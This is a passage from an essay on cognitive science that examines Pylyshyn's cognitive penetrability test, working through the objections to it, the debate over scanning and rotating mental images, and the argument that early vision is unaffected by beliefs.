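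| | Beliefs change it rationally | Beliefs do not change it rationally |
|---|---|---|
| Time grows through a loop | Not primitive | Not primitive |
| Fixed time | Not primitive | Possibly primitive |

Pylyshyn admitted that the two criteria are not guaranteed to pick out the same level. He called whether they do an interesting empirical question and recommended using every available criterion. If an operation must pass both tests to count as primitive, the tests can disagree without contradiction, because failing either one disqualifies the operation.

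The disagreement is more of a problem if we want to know where cognition begins. A process with many internal steps, none of which beliefs can affect, is too complicated to be a single primitive operation, but we can explain what it does without referring to the person's beliefs. To decide whether such a process is cognitive, we would have to know whether its intermediate states represent anything.

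### Which stage did the belief change?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Pylyshyn's 1980 article with commentaries by Stephen Stich, Martin Ringle, James Miller and others, followed by his response. In the 1984 chapter, Pylyshyn returns to the objections that had caused the most trouble.

The test is hard to apply in practice because we can observe only the whole person. If *f*₁ changes to *f*₂, the belief may have affected some other stage of the task rather than the supposed primitive operation. The people with the bricks might picture the crate's movement exactly as the others do, then wait before pressing the button because they think a heavy crate ought to take longer.

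Pylyshyn replied that this happens whenever anyone tests a model of mental processing, and that psychologists have developed methods for dealing with it. He cited Saul Sternberg's 1969 method, for example. Suppose that blurring a picture adds 60 milliseconds to a response and that changing a belief adds 40. If the two changes affect separate stages that run one after the other, together they should add 100 milliseconds. If they add 150, they probably affect at least one stage in common. The method assumes that each stage begins only when the one before it has finished, which may not be true.

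Signal detection theory offers another method, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to give a particular answer. Suppose people have to say whether a faint light appeared. Let *H* be the proportion of lights they correctly report and *F* the proportion of blank trials on which they wrongly report one. Sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. People who expect many lights might report 84 per cent of them and also give false alarms on 50 per cent of the blank trials. Since *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.5) is 0, their sensitivity is 1. If we then tell them that lights will be rare, they might report only 50 per cent and give false alarms on 16 per cent. Their sensitivity is 0 − (−1), which is still 1. The belief has made them more cautious about saying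 "yes", as it reasonably should, but it hasn't changed how well they can see the light.

*Cognitive penetration* (1999), a commentary on Pylyshyn's later work on vision, suggests that one way to challenge a claim of impenetrability is to look for effects of context on choices where cues available after perception are of no use. In a 1969 experiment of this kind, the psychologist Gerald Reicher briefly showed people a word such as WORK and asked whether the last letter was D or K. Both letters make a word, so knowing English didn't help them guess. People still did better than when they saw the letter alone or in a meaningless string. The word must have helped before the final guess, although years of reading may have changed the process itself, just as practice can add to the architecture.

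The same commentary raises a difficulty about attention. Pylyshyn allowed beliefs to direct attention before vision begins, and the attention he described could do a great deal of computation. A defender of impenetrability could then attribute almost any effect of belief on sensitivity to attention. I think this part of the objection still holds. Methods for separating stages can support a claim of impenetrability only if the defender says beforehand what each stage, including attention, can do.

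### People are not fully rational

The test looks for rational changes, but people often fail to change their minds when they should, or do so for bad reasons. Pylyshyn listed several causes: people cling to old beliefs, are misled by superficial cues, lose track of long arguments, and can't always retrieve a relevant belief.

He replied that rationality is an idealisation. A program doesn't explain everything a computer does either, since the computer's memory may fill up or a component may fail. We still explain the normal results by the program and the interruptions by the machine. Similarly, a woman who forgets that the shop closes early on Wednesdays, and walks there for nothing, acts on the beliefs she can retrieve at the time. Miller had called his commentary "Cognitive penetrability: let us not forget about memory", and memory does matter here. If a belief doesn't affect a process,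 the process may be unable to use beliefs of that kind, or the person may simply not have remembered it.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes negative results easy to explain away. A man might say he believes flying is safe and still grip the armrest during take-off. His fear may be impenetrable to the belief, or he may not quite believe what he says. To decide, we need evidence of the belief that is independent of his fear. If he books flights for his children without hesitation, he probably does believe flying is safe, which makes it more plausible that the belief doesn't affect his fear.

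Some irrational effects still depend on meaning. In a 1974 report, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a rigged wheel in front of people and then asking them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. The number gave people no reason to change their estimates, but the estimates moved towards it, so the effect clearly has something to do with what the numeral means.

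Pylyshyn allowed for cases like this by including heuristics, or rules of thumb, among the processes that call for a cognitive explanation. If people start from the number they have just seen and adjust it until it seems plausible, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, then they are operating on its meaning, though not very sensibly. But "rationally explicable" then covers effects that we can understand as reasoning of some sort, including bad reasoning. That makes the boundary less sharp, because with enough ingenuity we can find a rule of thumb to fit a great many effects.

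### Transducers and the tax audit

Beliefs also affect processes that few people would call cognitive. Someone who learns that she faces a tax audit may produce more stomach acid. If her belief about the audit affects her digestion, then digestion seems to be cognitively penetrable, and the test no longer separates cognitive processes from other biological ones.

Pylyshyn's reply depends on the idea of a *transducer*, a component of the architecture that links physical events to symbols in a fixed way, whatever the system believes. A computer keyboard contains simple ones. Pressing the A key closes a circuit and produces the code for A, whether the computer is running a word processor or a game. The same press warms the key slightly, but the computer has no code for the warmth, so the keyboard doesn't transduce it. A component that responds to a physical property transduces it only if the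 response produces a symbol that the system can use.

Pylyshyn set two main conditions on transducers. The physical side of a transducer must be describable in physical terms, such as the wavelength of light, and not in terms such as "a threatening letter". The transducer must also give the same output for the same input, regardless of context. An output transducer works in the opposite direction, from a symbol to a physical event, and must be just as reliable. A transducer may be very complicated biologically and still count as a single step for a theory of cognition.

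We can influence what reaches a transducer without penetrating it. If we look left because we expect someone to arrive from there, different light enters our eyes, but the cells at the back of the eye respond to light just as before. A narrower pupil likewise lets in less light without changing how those cells respond to a given amount.

The psychologist James Gibson had argued that people pick up information about their surroundings directly from light, without inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) defended what they called the "Establishment" view, which holds that perception involves memory and inference, and that inference is the transformation of mental representations. The 1984 chapter draws on their argument that the senses can pick up very few properties directly. We can see that a house is for sale, for example, but no pattern of light is common to all houses for sale. The eye responds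 to the light from the sign, and we infer that the house is for sale.

Pylyshyn thought the claim about digestion made Gibson's mistake in reverse. It assumes a direct link from the belief about the audit to the acid, but whether the acid flows depends on the person's other beliefs. She may know that her accounts are perfect, or that she had no income that year. She may believe, wrongly, that the tax authority holds audits to award prizes for the best-kept books. A transducer's response can't depend on such beliefs, because it has to be the same every time.

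We might try a more specific belief, that she is about to be fined. This doesn't work either, since she may be so rich that a fine wouldn't matter. Pylyshyn suggested that beliefs of this kind lead, through inference, to one of a small number of special cognitive states, which reliably go with particular states of the body. A full explanation would have three parts:

1. A biochemical account of how the amount of acid affects digestion.
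2. A cognitive account of how the letter, together with her other beliefs, leads her to the special state, perhaps a sense of threat.
3. An account of the transducer that links this state to the acid.

The word "digestion" can mislead us because it may refer to different systems in the same part of the body. One system takes in food and acid and produces glucose, among other things. Beliefs can change how much acid this system gets, but not what the acid does to the food. A larger system also takes in news about tax, and it is cognitively penetrable because part of it draws conclusions from the news.

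I find this a convincing answer to the objection, at least under the 1984 wording. Under the 1980 wording, any influence of belief counted, so the digestion example was a good counterexample. The transducer is the least secure part of the explanation. Pylyshyn offered it as a possibility, and psychologists still disagree about whether a state such as fear has a single bodily pattern. If it doesn't, the link between the sense of threat and the acid will need further analysis, but her beliefs about tax still would not alter the chemistry of digestion.

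### Biofeedback and placebos

Biofeedback seems harder to dismiss, because the effect is what the person wants, so the link between the desire and the effect looks rational. In a typical session, a machine plays a tone that falls as the person's heart slows, and with practice she learns to lower the tone. People have learned to influence their alpha rhythm, a pattern of electrical activity in the brain, in a similar way.

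The 1984 chapter treats this as similar to ordinary voluntary action. Suppose a baseball player sees an opponent about to steal third base and throws the ball there. His beliefs about the game explain his decision to throw. After that, physiology explains the movement of his arm, and physics explains the flight of the ball. Nobody thinks the ball's path is cognitively penetrable, even though the ball goes more or less where he intends.

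We can use the *f*₁ and *f*₂ procedure to see where the division falls in biofeedback. Suppose someone using biofeedback to slow her heart has discovered that slow breathing lowers the machine's tone. If we tell her that a rising tone now means a slower heart, she should start trying to raise it, so her use of the tone is penetrable. But slow breathing will affect her heart in the same way whatever she believes about the machine. The objection from biofeedback therefore fails if we can find a step like the breathing. The division is much harder to draw where people influence a bodily process and can't say how, though that may only mean that we know less about the steps.

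Placebos are an even harder case. People who believe they have received a painkiller often feel less pain, even if they received only salt water. As with the crate of bricks, the effect matches what they believe, but the match may not come from reasoning. In 1978, researchers studying dental surgery patients reported that naloxone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, reduced this relief.

Pylyshyn's approach would again divide the process into stages. The expectation of relief depends on what people believe about the injection, and the release of opioids affects pain by chemical means. We should ask whether a belief gives a reason for its effect, not only whether the effect resembles it. Believing that an injection relieves pain is a good reason to expect less pain, but not a reason to release opioids, which most people have never heard of. However, some people may report less pain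 because they assume that they must be feeling less, and that would be an inference. Both processes could produce the same rating on a questionnaire, so a match between belief and effect can't tell us which one occurred without evidence about the stages in between.

### Tampering from outside

The philosopher Georges Rey pointed out in 1980 that our beliefs and goals can influence anything we have learned to tamper with. His examples included the reproductive cycle of chickens, other people's feelings and the effects of brain surgery. If being influenced in this way is enough to make something cognitively penetrable, then almost everything is cognitively penetrable.

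Rey himself accepted that these influences don't take the right sort of path, and Pylyshyn called them indirect. A farmer who wants eggs in winter may leave a lamp on in the henhouse, because hens lay more when the days are long. His belief about hens explains why he turned on the lamp, but to explain why the hens laid, we also need to know that the lamp worked. If the bulb had failed, he could have had the same belief and goal and got no eggs.

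A fairly practical way to recognise indirect influence is to check whether the outcome depends on physical details, such as the form in which a belief reached the person or the wiring of a lamp. The content of the belief doesn't depend on these details, so if the outcome does, the content can't be the whole explanation. Pylyshyn said the same of psychosurgery, and of a robot that replaces its own chips.

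Direct and indirect influence are easiest to tell apart when the intervention is outside the person, as with the lamp in the henhouse. Someone who decides to concentrate on one voice in a crowded room also changes the conditions under which she hears, but she does so inside her own head. We therefore have to judge whether her decision alters the process of hearing or only what that process receives. Rey's examples don't defeat the test, but they show that it depends heavily on the distinction between direct and indirect influence.

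### Is "the right sort of influence" circular?

All these replies rely on distinguishing influences that operate through the content of beliefs, as reasoning does, from other influences. But the test was supposed to identify which processes involve reasoning. If we must already recognise reasoning to apply the test, its results may only reflect the opinions we started with.

Pylyshyn answered that psychologists rely on this judgement in every experiment. When they ask people to watch the left side of a screen, they assume that people do so because they understood the request, not because of how loud or long the sentence was. If we can make this judgement about instructions in general, we can also make it when we use instructions to change a belief.

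He also compared the test to the way linguists use judgements about grammar. Clear cases help linguists work out rules, which then help with sentences about which speakers have no useful opinion. Similarly, we can be quite sure that what people are told about the bricks affects them through its meaning. The test uses judgements like this to help with questions about the operations inside the mind, where we have no such reliable intuitions. People are especially likely to go wrong with images, where they confuse the properties of the thing imagined with those of the process of imagining it.

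This seems to me a good defence of the test as a method. Before the experiment, the experimenter can write down what someone who believed the crate was heavy ought to do. She can give the information aloud to some people and in writing to others, to check that its physical form doesn't matter. She can also change a second belief, such as whether the friend will help to push, and see whether the result changes as the reasoning predicts. She can do all this without already knowing whether the process belongs to the architecture.

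The test is less secure as a definition of cognition. It presupposes that explanations by belief form a distinct class with its own principles, and anyone who doubts this will not accept the definition. Some philosophers of perception have dropped the demand for a rational link for roughly this reason, because it builds Pylyshyn's theory into the question. They then need another restriction to avoid counting a belief that makes us turn our heads as penetrating our vision. Pylyshyn held that whether explanations by belief form a distinct class should be judged by the success or failure of theories that assume they do.

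### Physics and meaning

Kugler, Turvey and Shaw (1982), in *Is the “cognitive penetrability” criterion invalidated by contemporary physics?*, questioned the test using the physicist and chemist Ilya Prigogine's work on dissipative structures. These are orderly patterns that arise and persist in systems with energy flowing through them. For example, if we gently heat a thin layer of oil from below, the heat passes up through still liquid. When the temperature difference becomes large enough, the oil begins to circulate in regular cells, often with six sides. No rule or representation is needed to produce this pattern. Kugler and Turvey had already applied the same physics to the coordination of movement.

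Such systems matter here because Pylyshyn treated flexibility as a leading sign of cognition. A person who learns one new fact may behave quite differently, because changing one premise can have far-reaching effects on their reasoning. The oil also reorganises itself after a small change, but it does not reason from premises. Flexibility alone is therefore poor evidence of beliefs.

But the test requires more than flexibility. The oil's pattern depends on physical quantities such as its depth and the temperature difference, whereas the people who imagine the crate respond to the news about the bricks in the same way whether they hear it, read it or work it out from the manufacturer's label. Pylyshyn agreed that each event in the brain has a physical explanation. To invalidate his criterion, a single physical theory would have to explain why such different events have the same effect, without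 mentioning what the news means, and the example of the oil doesn't do that.

Stich objected to using meaning in psychological explanations. His 1980 commentary was titled "Computation without representation", and in a 1983 book he argued that psychology can describe mental processes by the form of the symbols alone. On this view, the form of a symbol in someone's head causes her to imagine the crate moving slowly, and the symbol's connection with real bricks adds nothing to the explanation. Pylyshyn also held that symbols have their effects through their physical form, so he couldn't simply reject the argument.

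If Stich is right, we would have to test whether *f*₂ follows from the rules by which the system transforms its symbols, rather than whether it makes sense given the content of a belief. In practice we would still need the content, because nobody knows what form the belief about the bricks takes in anyone's head. The experimenter bases her prediction that people will slow down on what "full of bricks" means, and she assumes that they know it too.

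## Mental imagery as the main test case

Pylyshyn used the penetrability test mainly in a long dispute about mental images. When we picture a map, we seem to see something spread out in front of us, with some places closer together than others. The two sides disagreed about whether an image has something like distances of its own, which would be part of the functional architecture, or whether we store it in the same symbolic form as other thoughts. Symbols needn't get bigger when the distances they represent do. For example, we can write that two towns are 500 kilometres apart in about as many letters as we need for 5 kilometres.

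### Turning shapes and crossing maps

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, rotated by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation would make them match. People pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". The mirror images kept them from answering by spotting a feature that only one object had.

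Participants answered correctly about 97 per cent of the time. For matching pairs, the average response time rose linearly with the difference in orientation, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the person, at 180 degrees. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate at roughly 60 degrees a second. Telling people in advance which way the object would have to turn cut their response time by at most 20 per cent, so they probably didn't spend most of that time deciding what to do.

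People took almost the same time to compare two drawings whether the object had been turned in the plane of the picture or in depth. Turning a drawing in its plane preserves the lengths and angles of its lines, while turning the object in depth shortens some lines and hides others. People who compared the flat drawings should therefore have found the pairs turned in depth harder. They said they had imagined one object turning in three-dimensional space until it lined up with the other. Shepard concluded that people turn the whole image through the angles in between, much as they would turn a real object.

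Stephen Kosslyn studied a different operation, moving attention across an image. In 1973 he had found that people who pictured a speedboat and focused on its motor took longer to find the anchor at the bow than a porthole in between. But the anchor would also come after the porthole in a list of the boat's parts that started at the motor, so people might have been going through a list instead of scanning an image. To test this, Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, separated distance from the number of items passed. People pictured three letters on a line and moved their attention from one end to a named letter. They took longer when the letter was further away, even with no other letters in between, and each letter they passed added more time.

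The best-known experiment in the paper used a map of an imaginary island with seven places on it, including a hut, a well and a lake. The places formed 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Eleven students practised drawing the map until they could put every place within about 6 millimetres of its true position. They then pictured the map, focused on one place and heard the name of another. If that second place was on the map, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when the speck arrived. The correlation between distance and the average time taken to press the button was 0.97.

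Another group only had to say, as fast as they could, whether the second place was on the map. Their response times barely correlated with distance (0.09). A third group "zoomed in" on the first place until the rest of the island no longer fitted into the image, and had to see the second place before answering. Nobody told this group to scan or mentioned a speck, but their times correlated strongly with distance (0.89). Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that distance affects response times only when people actually use the image, and that images preserve real distances in some form.

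*The medium and the message in mental imagery* (Kosslyn, 1981) described images as temporary data structures that people generate in "an analog spatial medium" from more abstract information in long-term memory. The medium would be the same whether someone pictured an island or a dog, so it would belong to the functional architecture. If the medium causes the delay, people's beliefs about the island or the task should not be able to remove that delay.

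### What kind of space would it be?

Kosslyn compared the medium of mental images to an array in a computer, which holds a picture as rows and columns of numbers. The numbers may be scattered across the memory chips, but the program treats row 3 as next to row 4. His account therefore did not require the brain to contain a flat surface with the image on it.

Pylyshyn objected that an array of this kind does not explain the scanning times. A computer can read the cell in row 1 and then the cell in row 90 as quickly as it can read two neighbouring cells. We could write a program that steps through all the cells in between, and its times would then grow with distance, but only because of a rule we could just as easily have left out. On a real surface, anything that slides from one place to another has to pass through the points in between. So either images occupy real space in the brain, or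 we need some other reason why people's attention passes through the points in between.

### The tacit-knowledge explanation

Pylyshyn found such a reason in the instructions. He thought that people asked to imagine something try to reproduce what it would be like to see it. If someone imagines a performance of the *Minute Waltz* and finishes in ten seconds, we'd say she hasn't done what we asked, and we wouldn't think to look for a one-minute mechanism in her brain. Similarly, everyone knows that a speck takes longer to fly farther, so people who imagine the flight properly will press the button later for more distant places.

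He used colours to make the same point. Many people who imagine a yellow filter on top of a blue one see green, and Kosslyn had suggested that such answers come from the way images represent colour. But we can imagine the overlap as any colour we like. People who don't know how filters combine generally get it wrong, and if we taught them, their answers should change.

What people know may also be false. Pylyshyn, in *Seeing and Visualizing*, describes unpublished studies in which Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. Their timing suggested that they expected the rings to fall at a constant speed, and heavy rings to fall faster than light ones. A real ball dropped from a height *h* takes

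*t* = √(2*h*/*g*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It takes about 0.56 seconds from five feet and 0.79 from ten. Someone who expects a constant speed will expect the time to double. Pylyshyn thought that imagined balls would probably follow the mistaken physics too, which would be odd if images obeyed laws of their own.

This knowledge is only about how things would look. People don't need to know how the visual system works or what the psychologist hopes to find.

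This explanation makes many imagery results hard to interpret. For example, people take longer to report whether an imagined mouse has whiskers if they imagine it as tiny. Kosslyn could explain this by the poor resolution of small images, and Pylyshyn by people's knowledge that small things are hard to see. Pylyshyn suggested comparing a large blurred image with a small sharp one, though he knew of nobody who had tried it. He expected the result to match real seeing unless people misunderstood the instructions. Kosslyn would expect the same, so choosing between their explanations requires cases where their predictions differ.

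### Removing the effect of distance

Pylyshyn looked for such cases by changing the task. He and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with a light at each place. People could switch the lights on and off, and whenever one came on, the previous one went out. The participants then imagined the same map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. The time between presses was unrelated to the distance between the lights.

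One possible objection is that nobody had asked these people to scan. Pylyshyn replied that this was his point, because people can imagine moving across the map slowly or quickly, or jumping. In a second experiment, participants focused on one place, heard the name of another, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first. They had to consider the map from the second place, but the question didn't draw attention to how they got there. Distance again had no effect.

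These results count against any architecture that forces attention to cross an image at a fixed speed, but they are less damaging to the idea that images are spatial. If the map with the lights were on a table, we could notice the lighthouse come on without following a path from the beach, even though the map is flat and has real distances on it. Kosslyn's group had also found that the effect of distance disappeared when people didn't need their images, and they never claimed that people always scan. But if people can choose whether to cross the map, the delay at least partly reflects which task they took on.

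It is also hard to tell which stage of the task has changed. People who gave compass directions may have used a different process from people who followed a speck. A more direct test would keep the scanning and change only a belief about it. For example, we could tell people that the speck flies through thick mud on the eastern half of the island. If they slowed down there, the rate of scanning would be penetrable, not just the decision to scan.

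### Does the image turn as a whole?

Rotation is different because Shepard and Metzler's participants had a problem to solve, and nobody asked them to imagine anything turning. In *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, Pylyshyn (1979) argued that if people rotate a whole image at once, as they would a rigid object, the rate shouldn't depend on the figure's complexity. He showed people a figure and then a test shape at various angles, and asked whether the shape was part of the figure. The apparent rate depended on both the figure's complexity and the difficulty of the final comparison.

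We can see why this matters by supposing that people turn one part at a time, in small steps. If a figure has *n* parts, each step covers an angle δ, and each part takes *c* seconds per step, then turning the figure through an angle θ takes

*n* × (θ/δ) × *c*.

If a mental image is turned one part at a time, the time still rises in a straight line with the angle, as Shepard and Metzler found, but the line is twice as steep for a figure with twice as many parts. If the whole image turned at once, the number of parts wouldn't affect the slope. A straight line alone therefore can't show that the image turns as a whole.

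Other evidence suggested that people work piece by piece. When Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter recorded eye movements during the task in 1976, people looked back and forth between the two drawings, apparently comparing features. Other researchers found no effect of angle with simpler figures that had an obvious landmark. But Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny had found no effect of complexity with irregular polygons. Pylyshyn's figures and task were quite different from theirs, so it isn't clear how far his result generalises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* points out that later experiments often showed only one figure at a time, so looking back and forth can't explain the effect of angle in them. People who had to say whether a tilted letter was normal or backward still took longer the further it was from upright.

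None of this shows that *beliefs* affect rotation, because a process can depend on the complexity of a figure without being penetrable. In a 1981 article, Pylyshyn counted both scanning and rotation as penetrable because instructions and the form of the task influenced both. By 2002, he thought that rotation was probably not penetrable and that tacit knowledge did not straightforwardly explain it. He attributed the pattern instead to the amount of computation the problem requires and to the limits of working memory.

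Borst, Kievit and colleagues (2011) tested whether beliefs could change mental rotation. Their instructions were meant to convince some people that they could turn a shape in one step, or needn't turn it at all, but response times still rose with the angle of rotation. In another experiment, people first watched unfamiliar objects turning at different speeds, but these speeds did not affect how fast they later turned the objects mentally. Some people may not have believed what they were told. Still, changed instructions had easily removed the effect of distance in mental scanning, which suggests that rotation depends much more than scanning on fixed capacities.

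If the rate of mental rotation depends on the number of parts in the object, rotation is made up of smaller steps and isn't a primitive operation. In the 1970s, David Marr and Keith Nishihara proposed a mechanism for one such step, which works out how a single corner would look after a turn. This mechanism would belong to the architecture, but it could operate on a symbolic description of the object, without a picture.

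Roger Shepard and Christine Feng showed people flat patterns of squares with two arrows marked on them, and asked whether the arrows would meet if the paper were folded up. People took longer to answer when more folds were needed. Pylyshyn compared this to finding the fourth letter after M. Most of us can only do it by going through N, O and P, because we learned the alphabet one letter at a time. Similarly, we know what a single fold does, and have to apply this knowledge once for each fold. Someone who memorised the effects of double folds could presumably skip some steps. So the times depend on how people's knowledge is organised, and we can learn very little from them about the form of people's images.

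### Scanning without instructions to scan

Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker designed an experiment in which people had no reason to imagine anything moving. They showed people a pattern of dots, removed it, then showed an arrow on the blank screen and asked whether it pointed at a place where a dot had been. Nobody told people to form an image or scan it, but they took longer to answer when the dot was further from the arrow.

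Finke and Pinker (1983) also found, in *Directional scanning of remembered visual patterns*, that the effect disappeared if people learned two seconds in advance where the arrow would be. Most used the time to work out the directions from that place to the dots. With only one second's warning, they seemed to mix this method with scanning, and the times grew only for the longest distances. People therefore choose whether to scan, but scanning further still takes longer when they do it to solve the problem rather than because they were asked to.

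Pylyshyn accepted that tacit knowledge might not be the whole explanation here. He also suggested that distant dots might be crowded by their neighbours and so hard to pick out. Borst and Kosslyn (2008), in *Visual Mental Imagery and Visual Perception*, therefore arranged the arrows so that distant dots were no more crowded than near ones. Thirty-six people did the task in three ways: with the dots still visible, just after the dots and arrow had flashed together for a quarter of a second, and from a mental image. The instructions for the imagery task were to picture the dots, with no mention of scanning.

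Each extra centimetre added 17 milliseconds with the dots visible, 14 after the flash, and 16 with a mental image. People who scanned quickly in one condition also tended to scan quickly in the others. In a second experiment, 36 new people built the image from long-term memory and took 25 milliseconds per centimetre, about twice as long as they took after a flash. But individual rates in the two conditions were even more closely correlated, at 0.85.

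Tacit knowledge seems an unlikely explanation for these results. At 16 milliseconds per centimetre, people took only about 120 milliseconds longer to answer for the furthest dots than for the nearest. They seem unlikely to have delayed their answers by such small and regular amounts to imitate seeing. They had also never had to judge an arrow from a pattern that vanished after a quarter of a second, and when questioned afterwards, none of them had expected distance to matter in that condition.

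The results therefore bear on the architecture, though perhaps more on that of attention than that of images. Pylyshyn had argued that when people imagine something while looking at a scene, they can attach its parts to real places, and the scene then supplies the distances. The blank screen could have been such a scene. But in a follow-up experiment, people kept their eyes closed and the researchers described each arrow by its coordinates, so no visible surface could supply the distances. People still took longer when the distance was greater.

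### Expectations and predictions

A simpler worry is that people might give psychologists the results they seem to want. Margaret Intons-Peterson showed in 1983 that experimenters' expectations could influence the results of imagery research. Pierre Jolicoeur and Kosslyn responded in 1985 by leading experimenters to expect a different pattern of scanning times, and the times still increased with distance. In the original map study, some people said that they had slowed down over the shortest distances because four of the places were so close together, but their times showed no slowing. We might have expected some if they had been acting out their beliefs about the task.

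Researchers have also asked people who haven't done an experiment to predict its results. When Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan did this in 1985, people often failed to predict the effect of distance on scanning. People who only heard a description of the arrow task could not predict the form of its results either. *Mental imagery doesn't work like that* (Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis, 2002) cited the 1985 study as evidence that people don't necessarily know what seeing something would be like.

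Pylyshyn replied that predicting the result of an experiment requires a theory of psychology, whereas the relevant knowledge is of how things look. This distinction is fair, since I may know how a friend walks without being able to predict his stride length. But Pylyshyn still needs another way to find out what people know, or he could attribute to them whatever knowledge fits the data. Howard's study of falling rings suggests one. He measured what people expected through the timing of their movements, without asking them for a theory, and psychologists could compare such measurements with the timing of events the same people imagine.

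Kosslyn and colleagues used the oblique effect to press this objection. We see fine stripes slightly better when they are vertical or horizontal than when they are diagonal, and experiments on imagery have found a similar difference. Hardly anyone has heard of the effect, which usually shows up only in a laboratory. Pylyshyn could say that people remember how such stripes looked, but he would then have to explain why they remember this and not how colours mix. A shared mechanism in vision and imagery seems more likely, though it needn't be pictorial.

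They also pointed out that tacit knowledge might itself take the form of pictures. Pylyshyn's explanation concerns what people know, whereas the dispute was about the form in which they represent it. He could be right about the flying speck, and images might still be spatial. Pylyshyn defended the "null hypothesis" that thinking with images uses the same form of representation as other thinking and differs only in its subject matter, but he admitted that he didn't really believe it. He thought nobody had yet explained what else differed.

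### People who cannot see images

If the rotation effect depends on visual images, people without them shouldn't show it. People with aphantasia report that they can't picture things. In 2024, Lachlan Kay, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson gave a large group of people with aphantasia two mental rotation tasks, one with block shapes and one with human figures. The aphantasic group was slower than other people but more accurate, and their times still increased steadily with the angle. They were also more likely to say that they had used an analytic strategy, while the others more often said that they had turned the object in their minds.

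The steady increase with angle therefore doesn't require the experience of watching an image turn. This supports Pylyshyn's warning that the experience may be a poor guide to the process behind it. It doesn't particularly support the tacit knowledge explanation, since people who never picture things have little reason to imitate the look of a turning object. They might still have spatial representations they are unaware of, so the result doesn't rule out Kosslyn's medium.

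People who have been blind from birth also show the rotation effect with objects they explore by touch, so the effect isn't specific to vision. Researchers generally assume that these people rotate an image based on touch or movement. People blind from birth can't be using knowledge of what seeing a rotation is like, though they do know how an object feels when it turns in the hand.

### The appeal to the brain

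Kosslyn accepted John Anderson's argument that behaviour alone can't settle what form mental representations take. But he thought facts about the brain could narrow the possibilities. Pylyshyn had asked for just this kind of independent constraint on the architecture.

The most important facts concern area 17, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Neighbouring points in the field of view activate neighbouring points in this area, and damage to a small patch of it leaves a blind spot in the corresponding place, so the area is literally a spatial medium. Kosslyn and colleagues counted 21 fMRI brain-scan studies of imagery, 15 of which found activity in area 17 or in neighbouring area 18, which has a similar layout. In one experiment, people imagined a bow-tie pattern either upright or on its side, and the activity in area 17 followed the imagined direction. Disrupting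 this region with magnetic pulses made people worse at both imagery and perception, which suggests that the activity isn't just a by-product.

Some evidence pointed the other way. Another commentary on Pylyshyn's article described experiments from around 1968 in which researchers recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of patients. When they asked the patients to imagine a target that had just made a cell respond, the cell did not respond again. They tested only five cells, so this evidence is weak. In 2001, researchers recorded from deeper regions involved in memory and found cells that responded to the same pictures whether people saw or imagined them.

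Pylyshyn's main objection was that activity in a spatial area needn't explain the results of the imagery experiments. Area 17 is flat, covers a limited field of view and shifts with the eyes. Yet people can imagine scanning in depth, and Kosslyn and colleagues noted in 1978 that many people report being able to scan to things behind them. Shepard and Metzler's participants turned objects in depth as quickly as on the page, which would be hard on a flat display. Borst and Kosslyn themselves thought that the images people scan are probably not in areas 17 and 18, partly because distance had the same effect in the 1978 map study whether or not the whole island fitted into the image.

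Area 17 also devotes much more space to the centre of the field of view than to the edges. If scanning meant moving across the cortex at a steady speed, crossing a given distance near the centre of an image should take longer than crossing the same distance near the edge. Kosslyn and colleagues replied that later visual areas allow for this, so that a centimetre of cortex counts as a larger distance when it represents the edge. This is a reasonable account of how the brain could use a distorted map, but it means that scanning time depends on the process that interprets the map, not just on the length of cortex between two points. As with the array in the computer, we would still have to explain why that process takes longer over greater distances.

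## Early vision, a complex process that beliefs may not reach

People usually imagine things on purpose, so it is not very surprising that their knowledge affects the result. They have much less control over what they see. In his 1999 article, Pylyshyn applied the penetrability test to vision and argued that a large part of it, which he called *early vision*, works the same way whatever the viewer believes or wants.

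Most psychology textbooks at the time taught the opposite. In 1947 Jerome Bruner had argued that people's values and needs affect what they see, and about 300 experiments in the next ten years seemed to support him. For example, poor children judged coins to be larger than richer children did, and people needed a longer look to recognise a black ace of hearts than a normal card. Bruner concluded that seeing is a kind of problem solving, in which people use whatever they know to work out what is in front of them.

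Pylyshyn accepted most of these results but thought that beliefs act either before or after early vision. Before it, a belief can direct attention to a place or a feature. Early vision then turns the light reaching the eyes into a description of the surfaces in view, including their three-dimensional shapes. Afterwards, the viewer uses memory to decide what the objects are. Someone who knows that Ms Jones is abroad may decide that the woman across the street isn't her, but the woman's face and coat will look the same as they would otherwise. Similarly, people may see the shapes and colours on an odd playing card quickly but take longer to decide which card it is.

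Hints are harder to explain this way. A photograph reduced to patches of pure black and white may look meaningless until we see the original, and after that the object is obvious. Pylyshyn thought hints work by guiding attention and helping people identify what they see. That may be right, but the patches also seem to form surfaces once we know what they show, and describing surfaces was supposed to be the job of early vision. However, the original photograph gives people new visual information as well as a new belief, so this isn't a clean test of whether beliefs reach early vision.

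### An illusion that survives the ruler

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length. One has an arrowhead at each end, and the other has reversed arrowheads that spread outwards. The second line looks longer.

We could apply Pylyshyn's procedure by asking a woman to adjust this second line until it looks as long as the first. Suppose the first is 10 centimetres long and she sets the second to 8. She then measures the original pair with a ruler and comes to believe that they are equal, but they still look unequal to her. If we ask her to match them by eye again, she will still set the second line to about 8 centimetres. A new belief does not shrink the illusion, although long practice can.

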